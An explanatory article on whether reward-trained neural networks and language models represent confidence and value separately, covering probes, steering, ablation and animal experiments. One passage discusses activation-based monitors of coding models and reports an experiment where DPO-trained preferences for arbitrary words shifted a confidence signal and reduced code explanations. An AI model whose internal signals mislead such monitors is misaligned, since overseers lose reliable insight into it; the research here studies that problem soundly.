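# Are confidence and value represented separately in neural networks trained with reward?

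## What confidence, value and separate representation mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system, such as an artificial neural network, by rewarding some outcomes and not others. Such a system can use estimates of how likely an outcome is and how much it is worth. Neuroscientists look for both estimates in the brains of animals and people, and machine-learning researchers now look for them in language models. A network might represent the two separately or represent only a blend of them.

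An agent, meaning any animal, person or program that chooses actions, might have two options. The first gives 10 points with probability 0.9, and the second gives 30 points with probability 0.3. Reward magnitude is how much reward an outcome brings if it occurs, here 10 or 30 points. Success probability is the actual chance that the rewarded outcome occurs, and expected success is the agent's internal estimate of that chance. In this example, the agent's estimates are correct. Value is the reward expected from a state or action, averaged over what may happen, so both options have a value of 9 points (0.9 × 10 and 0.3 × 30). An agent that stored only value could not tell these options apart, even though the first is rewarded three times as often.

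"Confidence" is the harder word to define, because people use it for expected success and for at least two other things. Decision confidence is the estimated probability that a choice already made is correct. In most perception experiments every correct answer earns the same reward, so the correct choice is the one most likely to be rewarded. When rewards are unequal, the best choice may be a different one. *A Unifying Normative Framework of Decision Confidence* (Johnson, Buice and Khalvati, 2024) shows this with a thought experiment. A person has to say whether a striped patch tilts left or right. A correct "left" earns ten units, a correct "right" earns one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. On one trial the person believes, with probability 0.7, that the patch tilts right. Answering "right" has a value of 0.7 and answering "left" has a value of 3, so the person answers "left". The chance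 of a reward is only 0.3, but the person's confidence in having made the best decision is probably above 0.5, and a strictly optimal agent would put it at 1.

Value confidence is how precise an estimate of value is, whatever the value is. An agent that has tried the small prize ten times and won nine times will estimate its value at 9 points, with a standard error of about one point. After a thousand tries and 900 wins, the estimate is still 9 points, but the standard error is only about a tenth of a point.

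Value confidence can be high when decision confidence is low, and vice versa. After trying two equally valuable prizes a thousand times each, the agent knows both values closely but has no reason to pick one over the other. After only ten tries, its estimates are imprecise, but an option worth roughly 9 points is still clearly better than one worth roughly 1 point.

Boldt, Blundell and De Martino (2019), in *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, measured people's confidence in both their value estimates and their choices. In the first experiment, 21 volunteers watched payouts from two slot machines, rated each machine's average payout, and rated their confidence in each estimate. On a quarter of the trials they instead picked a machine and rated their confidence in the pick. Volunteers who were surer of their value estimates, for both the machine they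 chose and the one they passed up, were also surer of their choices. In a second experiment, with 30 people, participants tried the lower-rated machine more often when they were less confident in the value of the higher-rated one, even after Boldt and colleagues accounted for the difference in rated value.

Confidence and value are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. In *Confidence Phenotypes*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld found that a mixture of the probability of being correct and overall value confidence best fitted people's ratings of decision confidence. One of the paper's public reviewers objected that both quantities change steadily as people learn, so the mixture may fit partly because it tracks time spent on the task. The same objection applies to any network whose skill and reward increase together during training.

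Animals cannot state how confident they are, so researchers often use a sure-bet task, in which the animal can give up a risky answer for a small certain reward. They treat choosing the certain reward as a sign of low confidence. Researchers can ask a language model directly how confident it is, and the confidence it states in words or numbers is its verbal confidence. Verbal confidence may not match the model's expected success.

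### How reward training works

An agent picks actions using its policy, a function that gives every possible action a probability in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out almost random. Training repeatedly lets the policy act, records the reward, and makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, which usually gets a single reward at the end.

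Raw reward is a noisy training signal, because 10 points may be a good result in one state and a poor one in another. Many training methods therefore add a critic, a network that estimates the value of the current state, meaning how much reward is still to come. The prediction error is the reward or updated value estimate that follows, minus the earlier estimate. Training makes an action more probable after a positive error and less probable after a negative one, and it uses the same errors to improve the critic's predictions.

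A well-trained critic predicts 9 points for both a 0.9 chance of 10 points and a 0.3 chance of 30. For the small prize, the error is +1 when the prize arrives and −9 when it doesn't. For the large prize, the errors are +21 and −9. Weighted by how often they occur, the errors average zero in both cases, so the critic has nothing more to learn. It can reach that point without ever producing the probability and the size of the prize as separate numbers.

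Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm common in early training of chat models, uses a copy of the language model as a critic, which makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word). Some popular methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 yield training signals of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every signal is zero. The group average replaces the critic's prediction, and the training program computes it outside the network. A language model trained with GRPO never has to output a forecast of its own reward, so any forecast that researchers find in its activations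 arose without training directly requiring one.

Tasks with checkable answers typically use a pass/fail reward, which takes only two values, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one (*F-GRPO*, 2026). A program assigns the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or running the model's code against tests. *F-GRPO* defines a prompt's success probability as the chance that an answer sampled from the policy is correct. This probability depends on both the model and the question, so it changes as the model learns. Under a pass/fail reward, it also rises and falls with value, as the next section explains.

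Predicting success differs from predicting reward. Lambert contrasts the critic with an outcome reward model, which learns from fixed labels to predict whether an answer will be correct. The critic learns to predict the remaining reward under the current policy, so its targets change when the policy changes. In PPO training of language models, this reward commonly includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With that penalty, two partial answers that are equally likely to be correct can have different values.

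Many qualities of an answer, such as tone or tact, can't be checked automatically, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to score each answer so that a wider gap in scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, that comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people favour the first answer in 73% of comparisons, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Researchers can fit the same kind of formula to a model's own choices to get a preference score, which ranks options by how strongly the model favours them. This score has no natural zero, and by itself it doesn't show whether the model favours an option because it is likely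 or because it is good.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a reward that the policy may fail to receive, so a change in expected success after DPO is a by-product of the training.

### Reading and changing what a network computes

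Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Liu and colleagues report that, in the language model LLaMA 7B, the summary of a text that a reward model would use consists of 4,096 activations. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which may rise or fall with a quantity such as confidence or value.

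A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from activations. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers create the training data by stopping a model's solution to a problem at each paragraph break, having the model finish it several times from there, and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. The paper calls the chance of success from a given break "value". The probe learns to read from the activations at that break how much the preceding paragraph raised or lowered this value.

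A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. The probe also has to be simple, since a powerful enough one could work out the tilt of a striped patch from the raw pixels, which would not show that the pixels represent a decision. Most researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only take weighted sums. Value is the product of probability and magnitude, and in general no weighted sum of those two numbers equals their product. A linear probe that reads value accurately over a wide range is therefore evidence that the network has already combined them.

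Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), who also use "value" to mean the likelihood of success, derived a direction from a guessing game with a hidden rule. They averaged a language model's activations just after its text satisfied the rule, subtracted the average from just before, and added the result to the model's activations on other tasks. A change in behaviour under steering shows that the direction can influence behaviour. But adding a large amount of the direction may produce activations that no ordinary input would, and the effect then reveals little about how the model normally works.

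In ablation, researchers silence chosen units or directions and test which abilities the network loses. Losing an ability suggests that the network needed them, although silencing them may also have disrupted other parts of the network. The network may also keep an ability that normally depends on them if other parts can support it.

### Three grades of separation

In the weakest grade of separate representation, researchers can read out both confidence and value from the network. The result depends on which cases they use. The table adds two options to the original two.

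| Reward magnitude | Success probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 27 |

Probability and value rise together in the bottom two rows, so in a study that used only those rows, a probe could decode either one from a single blended signal. The top two rows have the same value but different probabilities, and the two rows with a probability of 0.3 have different values. Probes can decode both quantities correctly across all four rows only if the network represents both in some form.

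A stronger grade of separation requires confidence and value to lie along different directions or in different units. Researchers often compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular when there are many activations. With 4,096 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A high cosine doesn't rule out separation either, because probes trained on data in which probability and value rise together tend to find overlapping directions whether or not the network has separate ones.

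The strongest grade is independent control, meaning that confidence and value can each change without the other and each has its own effect on behaviour. The standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which one manipulation changes only the first signal and another changes only the second. Raising an agent's expected success should make it decline the sure bet or stop double-checking its work, without changing its estimate of the prize. Raising its estimate of the prize should make it pursue the option harder, without changing its stated odds of success.

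This test is harder to interpret if a network computes value from expected success, because raising expected success should then raise value too. That would be a sign of a working system, not evidence that the two are blended. An experimenter can compensate by lowering the reward magnitude, which is how the small and large prizes came to have equal values. Alternatively, the experimenter can look for a double dissociation between expected success and the network's estimate of reward magnitude, since neither is a component of the other.

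The grade of separation a network reaches matters to anyone who wants to monitor it. Suppose a monitor reads "this is going well" from the activations of a model that is writing software. That signal may reflect confidence that the code will work or the value the model places on the outcome, and only the confidence bears on whether the code is sound. Jiang and colleagues produced a small version of this problem by using DPO to train models to prefer arbitrary words such as "grapefruit". The signal they interpret as expected success rose after a model wrote its preferred word, even though the word had no bearing on whether the code was correct. Models told to use the word in variable names also explained their code less, as they did when steered toward high expected success. The signal did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's prompt, and steering the signal there did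 not make the models choose the word more often. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal tracks confidence in the model's own course of action and not the appeal of the word.

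## When reward training makes value and confidence the same quantity

Suppose training gives a language model a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a maths question and 0 for each wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the question has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. In general, if p is the success probability,

value = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Value therefore equals success probability for every question, at every point in an answer and at every stage of training. A researcher would label each set of activations with p whether training a probe for value or for success probability, and would get the same probe either way, however much data they collected.

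Changing the rewards for success and failure doesn't separate value from confidence. If p is the probability of success, value is always the lower reward plus p times the gap between the two rewards. With rewards of 1 and −1, value is 2p − 1, so a 70% chance of success has a value of 0.4. Value still rises linearly with p, so a linear probe would find the same direction for value and confidence.

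The choice of training algorithm makes no difference either. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms, given pass/fail rewards, all maximize some function of p. REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward, maximizes p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains a model only on its correct answers, maximizes roughly the logarithm of p, and GRPO maximizes roughly the arcsine of the square root of p. The functions weight questions differently; under GRPO, a small gain in p counts about five times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5. But they all increase with p, so they have the same optimum on a single question.

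Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can make value differ from success probability. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its worth with every step, and two partial answers each have an 80% chance of success. If one has 10 steps left and the other has 100, their values are 0.72 and 0.29. A probe that distinguished value from success probability might only be detecting how much of the answer remained.

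The probability a model assigns to its own answer is also a poor substitute for expected success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example in which three of five possible outputs are correct. One policy always produces the same correct output. Another produces the three correct outputs with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Both always succeed, so a pass/fail reward favours neither, but the second policy gives no output a probability above 0.44. Some methods reward calibrated confidence directly to make a model's probabilities meaningful. *SanSi* (2026) does this by subtracting the probability the model assigned to its answer from its reward.

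### Varying the size of the prize

If success has probability p and earns m points, and failure earns nothing, value is p × m. To separate value from confidence, an experimenter has to vary m independently of p. If m is always 5, value is 5p, so value and confidence still rise together. A maths test that gave more points for harder questions would not work either, because the number of points would indicate the chance of success.

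The simplest suitable design pairs every probability with every prize. The table gives the value of each combination.

| Success probability | Prize of 1 | Prize of 2 | Prize of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Probability and prize are uncorrelated across these nine options, but each correlates with value. The covariance of value and p is the average prize times the variance of p, or 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. Dividing by the standard deviations of p (0.245) and value (0.721) gives a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between value and prize is also 0.68. A probe that read only expected success, or only reward magnitude, would therefore look like a fairly good probe for value.

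A weighted sum of probability and prize would do even better. The best one, 1.2 + 2(p − 0.6) + 0.6(m − 2), has a correlation of 0.96 with value, and a linear probe could reach that correlation on a network that had never multiplied the two numbers. The sum is exact for five of the nine options and wrong by 0.3 at the four corners of the table. For example, it gives 1.2 for a 0.9 chance of 1 point, a 0.3 chance of 3 points and a 0.6 chance of 2 points, although the first two are worth only 0.9. The errors at the corners are therefore better evidence of whether the network multiplies probability by prize than the overall correlation is.

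An experimenter can separate probability from value by comparing options of equal value, like the earlier prizes of 10 and 30 points. The table contains three such pairs, including a 0.9 chance of 1 point and a 0.3 chance of 3 points. A signal that differs within these pairs can't be value alone, but it might be reward magnitude, since the more likely prize is always the smaller one. To rule that out, the experimenter can hold the probability at 0.9 and raise the prize from 1 point to 3. Expected success should stay the same and value should triple.

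*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes comparisons of this kind, such as a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of twice as much. When the gamble had the higher expected value, GPT-5.2 took it 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 84% of the time. When the expected values were equal, they gambled only 28% and 32% of the time, respectively, so something other than expected value was affecting their choices. However, these figures pool gains with losses, and choices alone can't show which internal quantity was responsible.

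Losses also help separate value from probability. An option that loses m points with probability p has a value of −p × m. As p increases, a signal for likelihood should rise for both prizes and losses, while a signal for value should rise for prizes and fall for losses. Adding losses of 1, 2 and 3 points to the table cuts the correlation between value and p from 0.68 to zero, but raises the correlation between value and the size of the outcome, with losses counted as negative, to 0.93.

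A network facing a loss might also treat avoiding it as success. Its expected success would then fall as the loss became more likely, just as value does. Varying the penalty for wrong answers avoids this ambiguity. An answer with a 0.6 chance of earning 2 points is worth 1.2 points if mistakes have no penalty and 0.4 if they lose 2 points, but its chance of being right is the same in both cases.

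Researchers also have to define success before they start. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows how to recast any reward between 0 and 1 as a pass/fail draw with the same average, so that a sure reward of 0.3 becomes a 30% chance of 1. If we divide the prizes in the table by 3, this method turns both a 0.9 chance of 1 point and a 0.3 chance of 3 points into a 30% chance of "success". The change doesn't affect which policy is best, but a probe trained on the new labels to measure confidence would measure value instead.

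### When a network has reason to keep both

In a fixed task, a network can choose well using value alone. If it always faced the nine options in the table, it could memorise their values and pick the highest without recording why each option had its value. Separate estimates become useful when the terms of the task can change.

Suppose one option gives 1 point with probability 0.9 and another gives 3 points with probability 0.3, and a network has learned that each is worth 0.9 points. Its input then shows that the prize for either option is now 2 points. A network that stored the probabilities can immediately compute the new values, 1.8 and 0.6, while one that stored only the old values has to learn the new ones by trial and error.

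The option to abstain has a similar effect when the penalty for a mistake varies. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.5. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. A network with a separate estimate of its chance of being right can apply either threshold immediately. If the penalty were fixed, the network would only need to compare the values of answering and abstaining, which doesn't require a separate confidence estimate.

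How much an agent should spend on information about an option depends on the option's probability of success, even when its expected value stays the same. Suppose an agent can fall back on a sure 0.5 points, and can spend points to learn in advance whether an option will succeed. For a 0.9 chance of 1 point, the check helps only in the 10% of cases where the option would fail and the agent can switch to the fallback, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. For a 0.3 chance of 3 points, which has the same expected value, the check is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, seven times as much.

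*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue goals. If an agent does well on a wide enough range of goals with many steps, its policy must contain the information needed to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The guaranteed accuracy of these estimates improves as the goals get longer. For an optimal agent and an event with a probability of 0.5, an estimate from goals of up to 51 steps is off by at most 0.1. An agent that only pursues immediate goals can behave perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities involved, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

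*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) gives a procedure for extracting such a probability. The researchers have the agent choose between two goals, such as making an action succeed exactly six times or exactly seven times in nine tries, and infer from its first move which goal it has chosen. If the action works 72% of the time, a perfect agent prefers seven successes to either six or eight. Those two preferences place the probability between 70% and 80%. The researchers also found that an agent needs accurate probabilities only for the events its goals depend on, and can succeed even if it is completely wrong about the rest.

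These theorems support the idea that varied demands push a network to learn probabilities, but they don't establish that it represents probability and value separately. Each goal is either achieved or missed, so there is no reward magnitude to separate from probability. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the information is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They contrast their result with an older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which any agent whose choices obey certain rules acts as if it had beliefs about probability and separate numbers for how good outcomes are. Even an agent that acts at random may fit that description, so a network's choices can be consistent with separate probabilities and values even if it computes neither.

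### What a policy reveals about value

GRPO and similar methods never train a language model to predict its reward, so it may seem odd to look for value inside one. The usual motivation comes from a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) describes the best policy in this setting, which people call soft-optimal. Let Q be the value of taking a particular action, V the value of the state before the action, π the probability that the policy takes the action, and τ a "temperature" that sets the size of the bonus. Then

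log π = (Q − V) / τ.

The higher an action's Q, the more often the policy takes it. V is the term that makes the action probabilities add up to 1. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses this relation to suggest that a capable policy may implicitly encode information about value. The paper presents this as motivation for its search for "value neurons", not as proof.

The relation isn't proof, because a policy depends only on the differences in value between actions. Suppose two approaches have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy question, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. With a temperature of 0.1, the soft-optimal policy takes the better approach 73% of the time on both questions, so these percentages alone don't show which question is easy. A network could produce them by computing that the first approach is better by 0.1, without estimating how likely either is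 to work.

Even if a network computed V, it would not have computed its chance of success, because V includes the bonus for variety. On the easy question, V is 0.93, but the policy succeeds 87% of the time.

The 73% is closer to decision confidence. Johnson and colleagues use the same mathematics to model how sure people are that they chose the best option, with confidence growing exponentially with the expected reward of the option they picked. At the same temperature, their formula would give 73% for both questions, although the chance of success is very different. In data on 33 people choosing between foods, the formula explained 21 people's confidence ratings better than a simple ratio of expected rewards did. In a task with tilted patches and unequal payoffs, it also explained the ratings of five of ten people better than a model based on perception alone. The experimenters had told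 everyone to rate their perception, so people evidently don't always report the kind of confidence they are asked for.

A designer can build value into a policy. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) treats a language model's raw output scores as estimates of Q and derives both V and the policy from them. Ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of those scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model were ideally soft-optimal, an outside observer could calculate the starting V from the temperature and a complete answer's final reward and probability. But the network wouldn't have to do that calculation to produce the answer.

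*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the policy doesn't need to represent value. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and to act perfectly, its policy network only has to distinguish good parts, which it should accept, from defective ones, which it should reject. Value depends on how many parts remain, which doesn't affect whether to accept the current part. A network that kept only value couldn't tell a good part from a defective one, and its best strategy would be to reject everything.

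Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 16 video games with separate networks for the policy and the critic. Nothing trained the policy network to predict value, yet in PPO agents its activations carried 37% more information about value than the activations of a single network shared by both. Much of the increase came from the input, because the critic had influenced which situations the agent reached, and in those situations the screen contained more information about value. The policy network extracted about the same fraction of the available information as the shared network. A probe can therefore find value in a policy network because the input contained it, whether or not the network computes it.

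### From reading the quantities to changing them

The same worry is greatest when the prompt states the quantities outright. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), a prompt offers a language model a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens (the experiment's currency) and a 50% chance of some other amount. This suits the paper's purpose of steering how much risk a model takes, but it would not suit a test of whether confidence and value are represented separately. A probe could recover both the odds and the prize just because the model has to retain the text of its prompt. The odds are also fixed, so the gamble's value is always half the stated prize, which makes value and reward magnitude as inseparable as value and success probability are under pass/fail reward.

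A better test would have the model estimate its own chance of success, for instance from a question's difficulty, and use a separate cue to set the size of the reward at random. Some animal experiments already work this way. In *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward*, Zhu and Erlich (2021) trained rats on a task where the pitch of a tone determines the correct side and flashing lights independently mark the side with the larger reward.

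*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes two statistical controls that can make probe results more informative. In a control task, researchers check whether a probe has found something in the activations or has just learned the task. In conditional probing, they compare how well a probe works with and without a control variable. A researcher studying value could use p and m as controls and test whether the activations add information beyond a weighted sum of the two. The paper notes that its own method, which also controls for correlated features, is observational and can't establish what information the model uses.

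Two experiments show that probes can read information that a network barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested and how far it was from other positions, even in unfamiliar kinds of strings, but ablating the directions the probes found had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in a version of Google's Gemma 2 model and broke it down into simpler features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

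Strong evidence for separate representation therefore requires a double dissociation in behaviour. Suppose a network is considering a 0.6 chance of 2 points, worth 1.2 points. An experimenter could raise its expected chance of success to 0.9 or its estimate of the prize to 3 points. Either change raises the value to 1.8 points, so both should make the network pursue the option equally hard. To tell the changes apart, the experimenter needs one behaviour that depends only on the probability and another that depends only on the prize. The first can be giving up points for an advance check, with the same fallback of 0.5 points as before. The second can be choosing between the prize for certain and 2.5 points for certain.

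| What the network represents | Value | Worth of an advance check | Choice between the guaranteed prize and 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 chance of 2 points | 1.2 | 0.20 | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 chance of 2 points | 1.8 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |
| 0.6 chance of 3 points | 1.8 | 0.20 | The prize |

If the network estimates its chance of success and the value of the prize separately, raising the first estimate should make it give up less for the check without changing its choice between guaranteed amounts. Raising the second should change that choice but not how much it gives up for the check. A network with a single blended signal couldn't show this pattern, because both interventions would raise that signal from 1.2 to 1.8.

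The experimenter would need to find both halves of the pattern. If raising expected success changed the price of the check but not the choice between guaranteed amounts, the choice might be harder to influence. The other intervention would rule that out if it changed the choice but not the price. The experimenter would also need to show that random changes of the same size to the activations don't have the same effects, and that the pattern holds for questions and prizes not used to find the two directions.

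Interventions on pass/fail tasks can't show a double dissociation between value and confidence. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* found that silencing value neurons sharply lowered a model's maths scores, but value and expected success would be the same signal in that task. Failing to find a double dissociation would not prove that a network blends the two, either, because it may keep separate estimates that adding or removing a single direction can't isolate.

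## Recordings from animals that vary evidence and reward

Researchers can change an animal's chance of success by making a stimulus clearer or fainter, and the size of its reward by giving more or less water or juice. Many experiments on confidence changed only the stimulus, so value and confidence rose together, as they do under pass/fail reward. Those experiments supplied the standard ways of recognising confidence in behaviour and brain activity, and later experiments varied the reward as well.

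### A statistical model of confidence

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort odours into two categories. Odours closer to the boundary between the categories were harder to sort. To recognise a confidence signal in the rats' neurons, the researchers needed to predict how confident a rat should be on each trial, which can be done with a simple statistical model. The version here comes from Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, who applied it to mice that reported whether a striped patch was on the left or right.

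Let s be the strength of the evidence, positive when the patch is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The mouse's percept, x, is s plus random noise, so the same patch produces different percepts on different trials. The mouse chooses right if x is above zero and left if x is below zero. The further x is from zero, the less likely it is that noise put it on the wrong side. If the mouse treats all strengths on both sides as equally likely beforehand, then

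confidence = Φ(|x| / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A percept right on the boundary gives a confidence of 0.5, and a percept one standard deviation away gives 0.84.

The table shows the average confidence this formula produces.

| Strength of evidence (in units of σ) | Choices that are correct | Average confidence when correct | Average confidence when wrong |
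|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Confidence rises with evidence on correct trials and falls with evidence on errors. Suppose the patch is on the right, the evidence has strength s, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1. The probability density of a percept at distance y from the boundary is then proportional to exp(−y²/2 + sy) on the correct side and exp(−y²/2 − sy) on the wrong side. As s grows, large distances, which give high confidence, become more common on the correct side and rarer on the wrong side. An error happens only when noise pushes the percept across the boundary, and when the evidence is strong, the percept rarely lands far past it.

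The mouse's confidence is accurate over the full mix of trials that it expects, so the average of 0.75 with no evidence isn't overconfidence. The mouse is right on only half of those trials, but it can't tell that they contain no evidence.

Researchers call this pattern the folded X. On a graph that runs from strong evidence for "left" to strong evidence for "right", correct trials form a V and errors form an upside-down V, together making an X. Folding the graph down the middle leaves two lines that start together and spread apart.

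Kepecs and colleagues found neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, whose firing differed between correct and wrong choices of equal difficulty. The difference appeared after the choice but before the rat learned the outcome. This pattern distinguishes confidence from difficulty, because a difficulty signal would be the same on correct and wrong trials with the same stimulus. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) add in their review, *Metacognition in human decision-making*, that the rats' recent history of rewards could not explain the difference in firing.

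The folded X does not distinguish confidence from value when every correct choice earns the same reward, because a value signal then has the same shape. This limit also applies when researchers look for the pattern in language models trained with pass/fail reward.

### Betting and waiting

Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, argue that researchers can study confidence without asking subjects to report it, by measuring behaviour that should depend on it, such as choosing the guaranteed reward in the sure-bet task. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, used this task with two monkeys, which watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and then reported the main direction of motion with an eye movement. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared at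 least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys couldn't predict whether this option would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they were offered the sure reward and declined it, they were more accurate than on trials without the offer, at almost every strength and duration of motion. This was true even among trials that repeated exactly the same dots, so a simple rule such as avoiding dots that look difficult cannot explain it. Their decision to take or decline the sure reward therefore depended on how good their evidence was on that particular trial, which varies even when the stimulus is the same.

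Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey brain where firing builds up as evidence accumulates for an eye movement. A neuron fired strongly before the monkey chose the target that neuron responded to, and weakly before the monkey chose the opposite one. When the monkey was going to take the sure reward, firing was intermediate, even before the target for that reward appeared. A mixture of strong firing on some trials and weak firing on others could not fully explain the intermediate average, because it would have varied more from trial to trial than the recordings did.

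A bet depends on the values of both options, so it measures confidence only if the reward sizes stay fixed. If the sure reward is worth 80% of the full one, a monkey maximizing its juice should take it whenever its confidence is below 0.8. If the sure reward shrank to 60%, the threshold would drop to 0.6, and a monkey with a confidence of 0.7 would no longer take it. Kiani and Shadlen used this effect, adjusting the ratio of rewards until the monkeys took the sure option on nearly half the trials.

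The neurons might therefore have been signalling expected reward. Kiani and Shadlen reply that the objective value of answering rises with the strength of motion, but firing before the third target appeared hardly changed with strength on trials where the monkeys went on to decline that target. They concede that a monkey's subjective expected value is "synonymous with certainty" in this task. Because the reward for correct answers was fixed, the recordings cannot separate certainty from subjective expected value. Researchers who give the sure-bet task to small artificial networks face the same difficulty.

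Yeung and Summerfield dispute a different part of the interpretation, the claim that confidence reflects only the state of the evidence at the moment of choice. People sometimes change their minds after they begin to respond, usually from a wrong answer to a right one, so processing after the choice must also contribute to confidence.

Other experiments measure how long an animal waits for its reward. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is equally likely to arrive at any moment, after 5 seconds on average, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The longer the animal waits without a reward, the more likely it is that the answer was wrong. If the animal could earn 0.1 points per second by starting a new trial, it should give up when the expected reward per second of waiting falls below that. The table shows the best waiting times.

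| Confidence at the start | Wait for 1 point | Wait for 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 0.9 | 11.0 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

Waiting time depends on both confidence and reward magnitude, and doubling the reward adds 5.5 seconds at every level of confidence. A brain manipulation that made the reward seem smaller should therefore shorten all waits by the same amount. One that removed confidence should make waits equally long after strong and weak evidence.

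In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019) had rats judge whether blurred stripes were horizontal or vertical, and rewarded 70% of correct answers after an unpredictable delay. The rats waited 4.7 seconds longer on average after correct answers than after wrong ones. When the researchers used a drug to silence neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, how long the rats waited no longer depended on the strength of the evidence. Silencing the basolateral amygdala shortened waits by about 4.6 seconds regardless of the evidence. Neither treatment made the rats less accurate.

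This falls short of a double dissociation between confidence and value. Silencing the cingulate cortex also lengthened waits by 3.5 seconds on average, so it did more than remove confidence. An animal that was more averse to waiting would shorten all its waits too, and Stolyarova and colleagues interpret the amygdala result as greater impulsivity. They never changed the size of the reward, which could have helped show whether the amygdala affects how much the animal values the reward or how willing it is to wait. Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence* describes an experiment in which rats also needed the orbitofrontal cortex to adjust their waits optimally to their confidence.

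The rats' waits also departed from the folded-X pattern, because the rats waited longer after errors when the evidence was stronger. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people showed the same departure, with their confidence in their errors rising with the strength of the motion.

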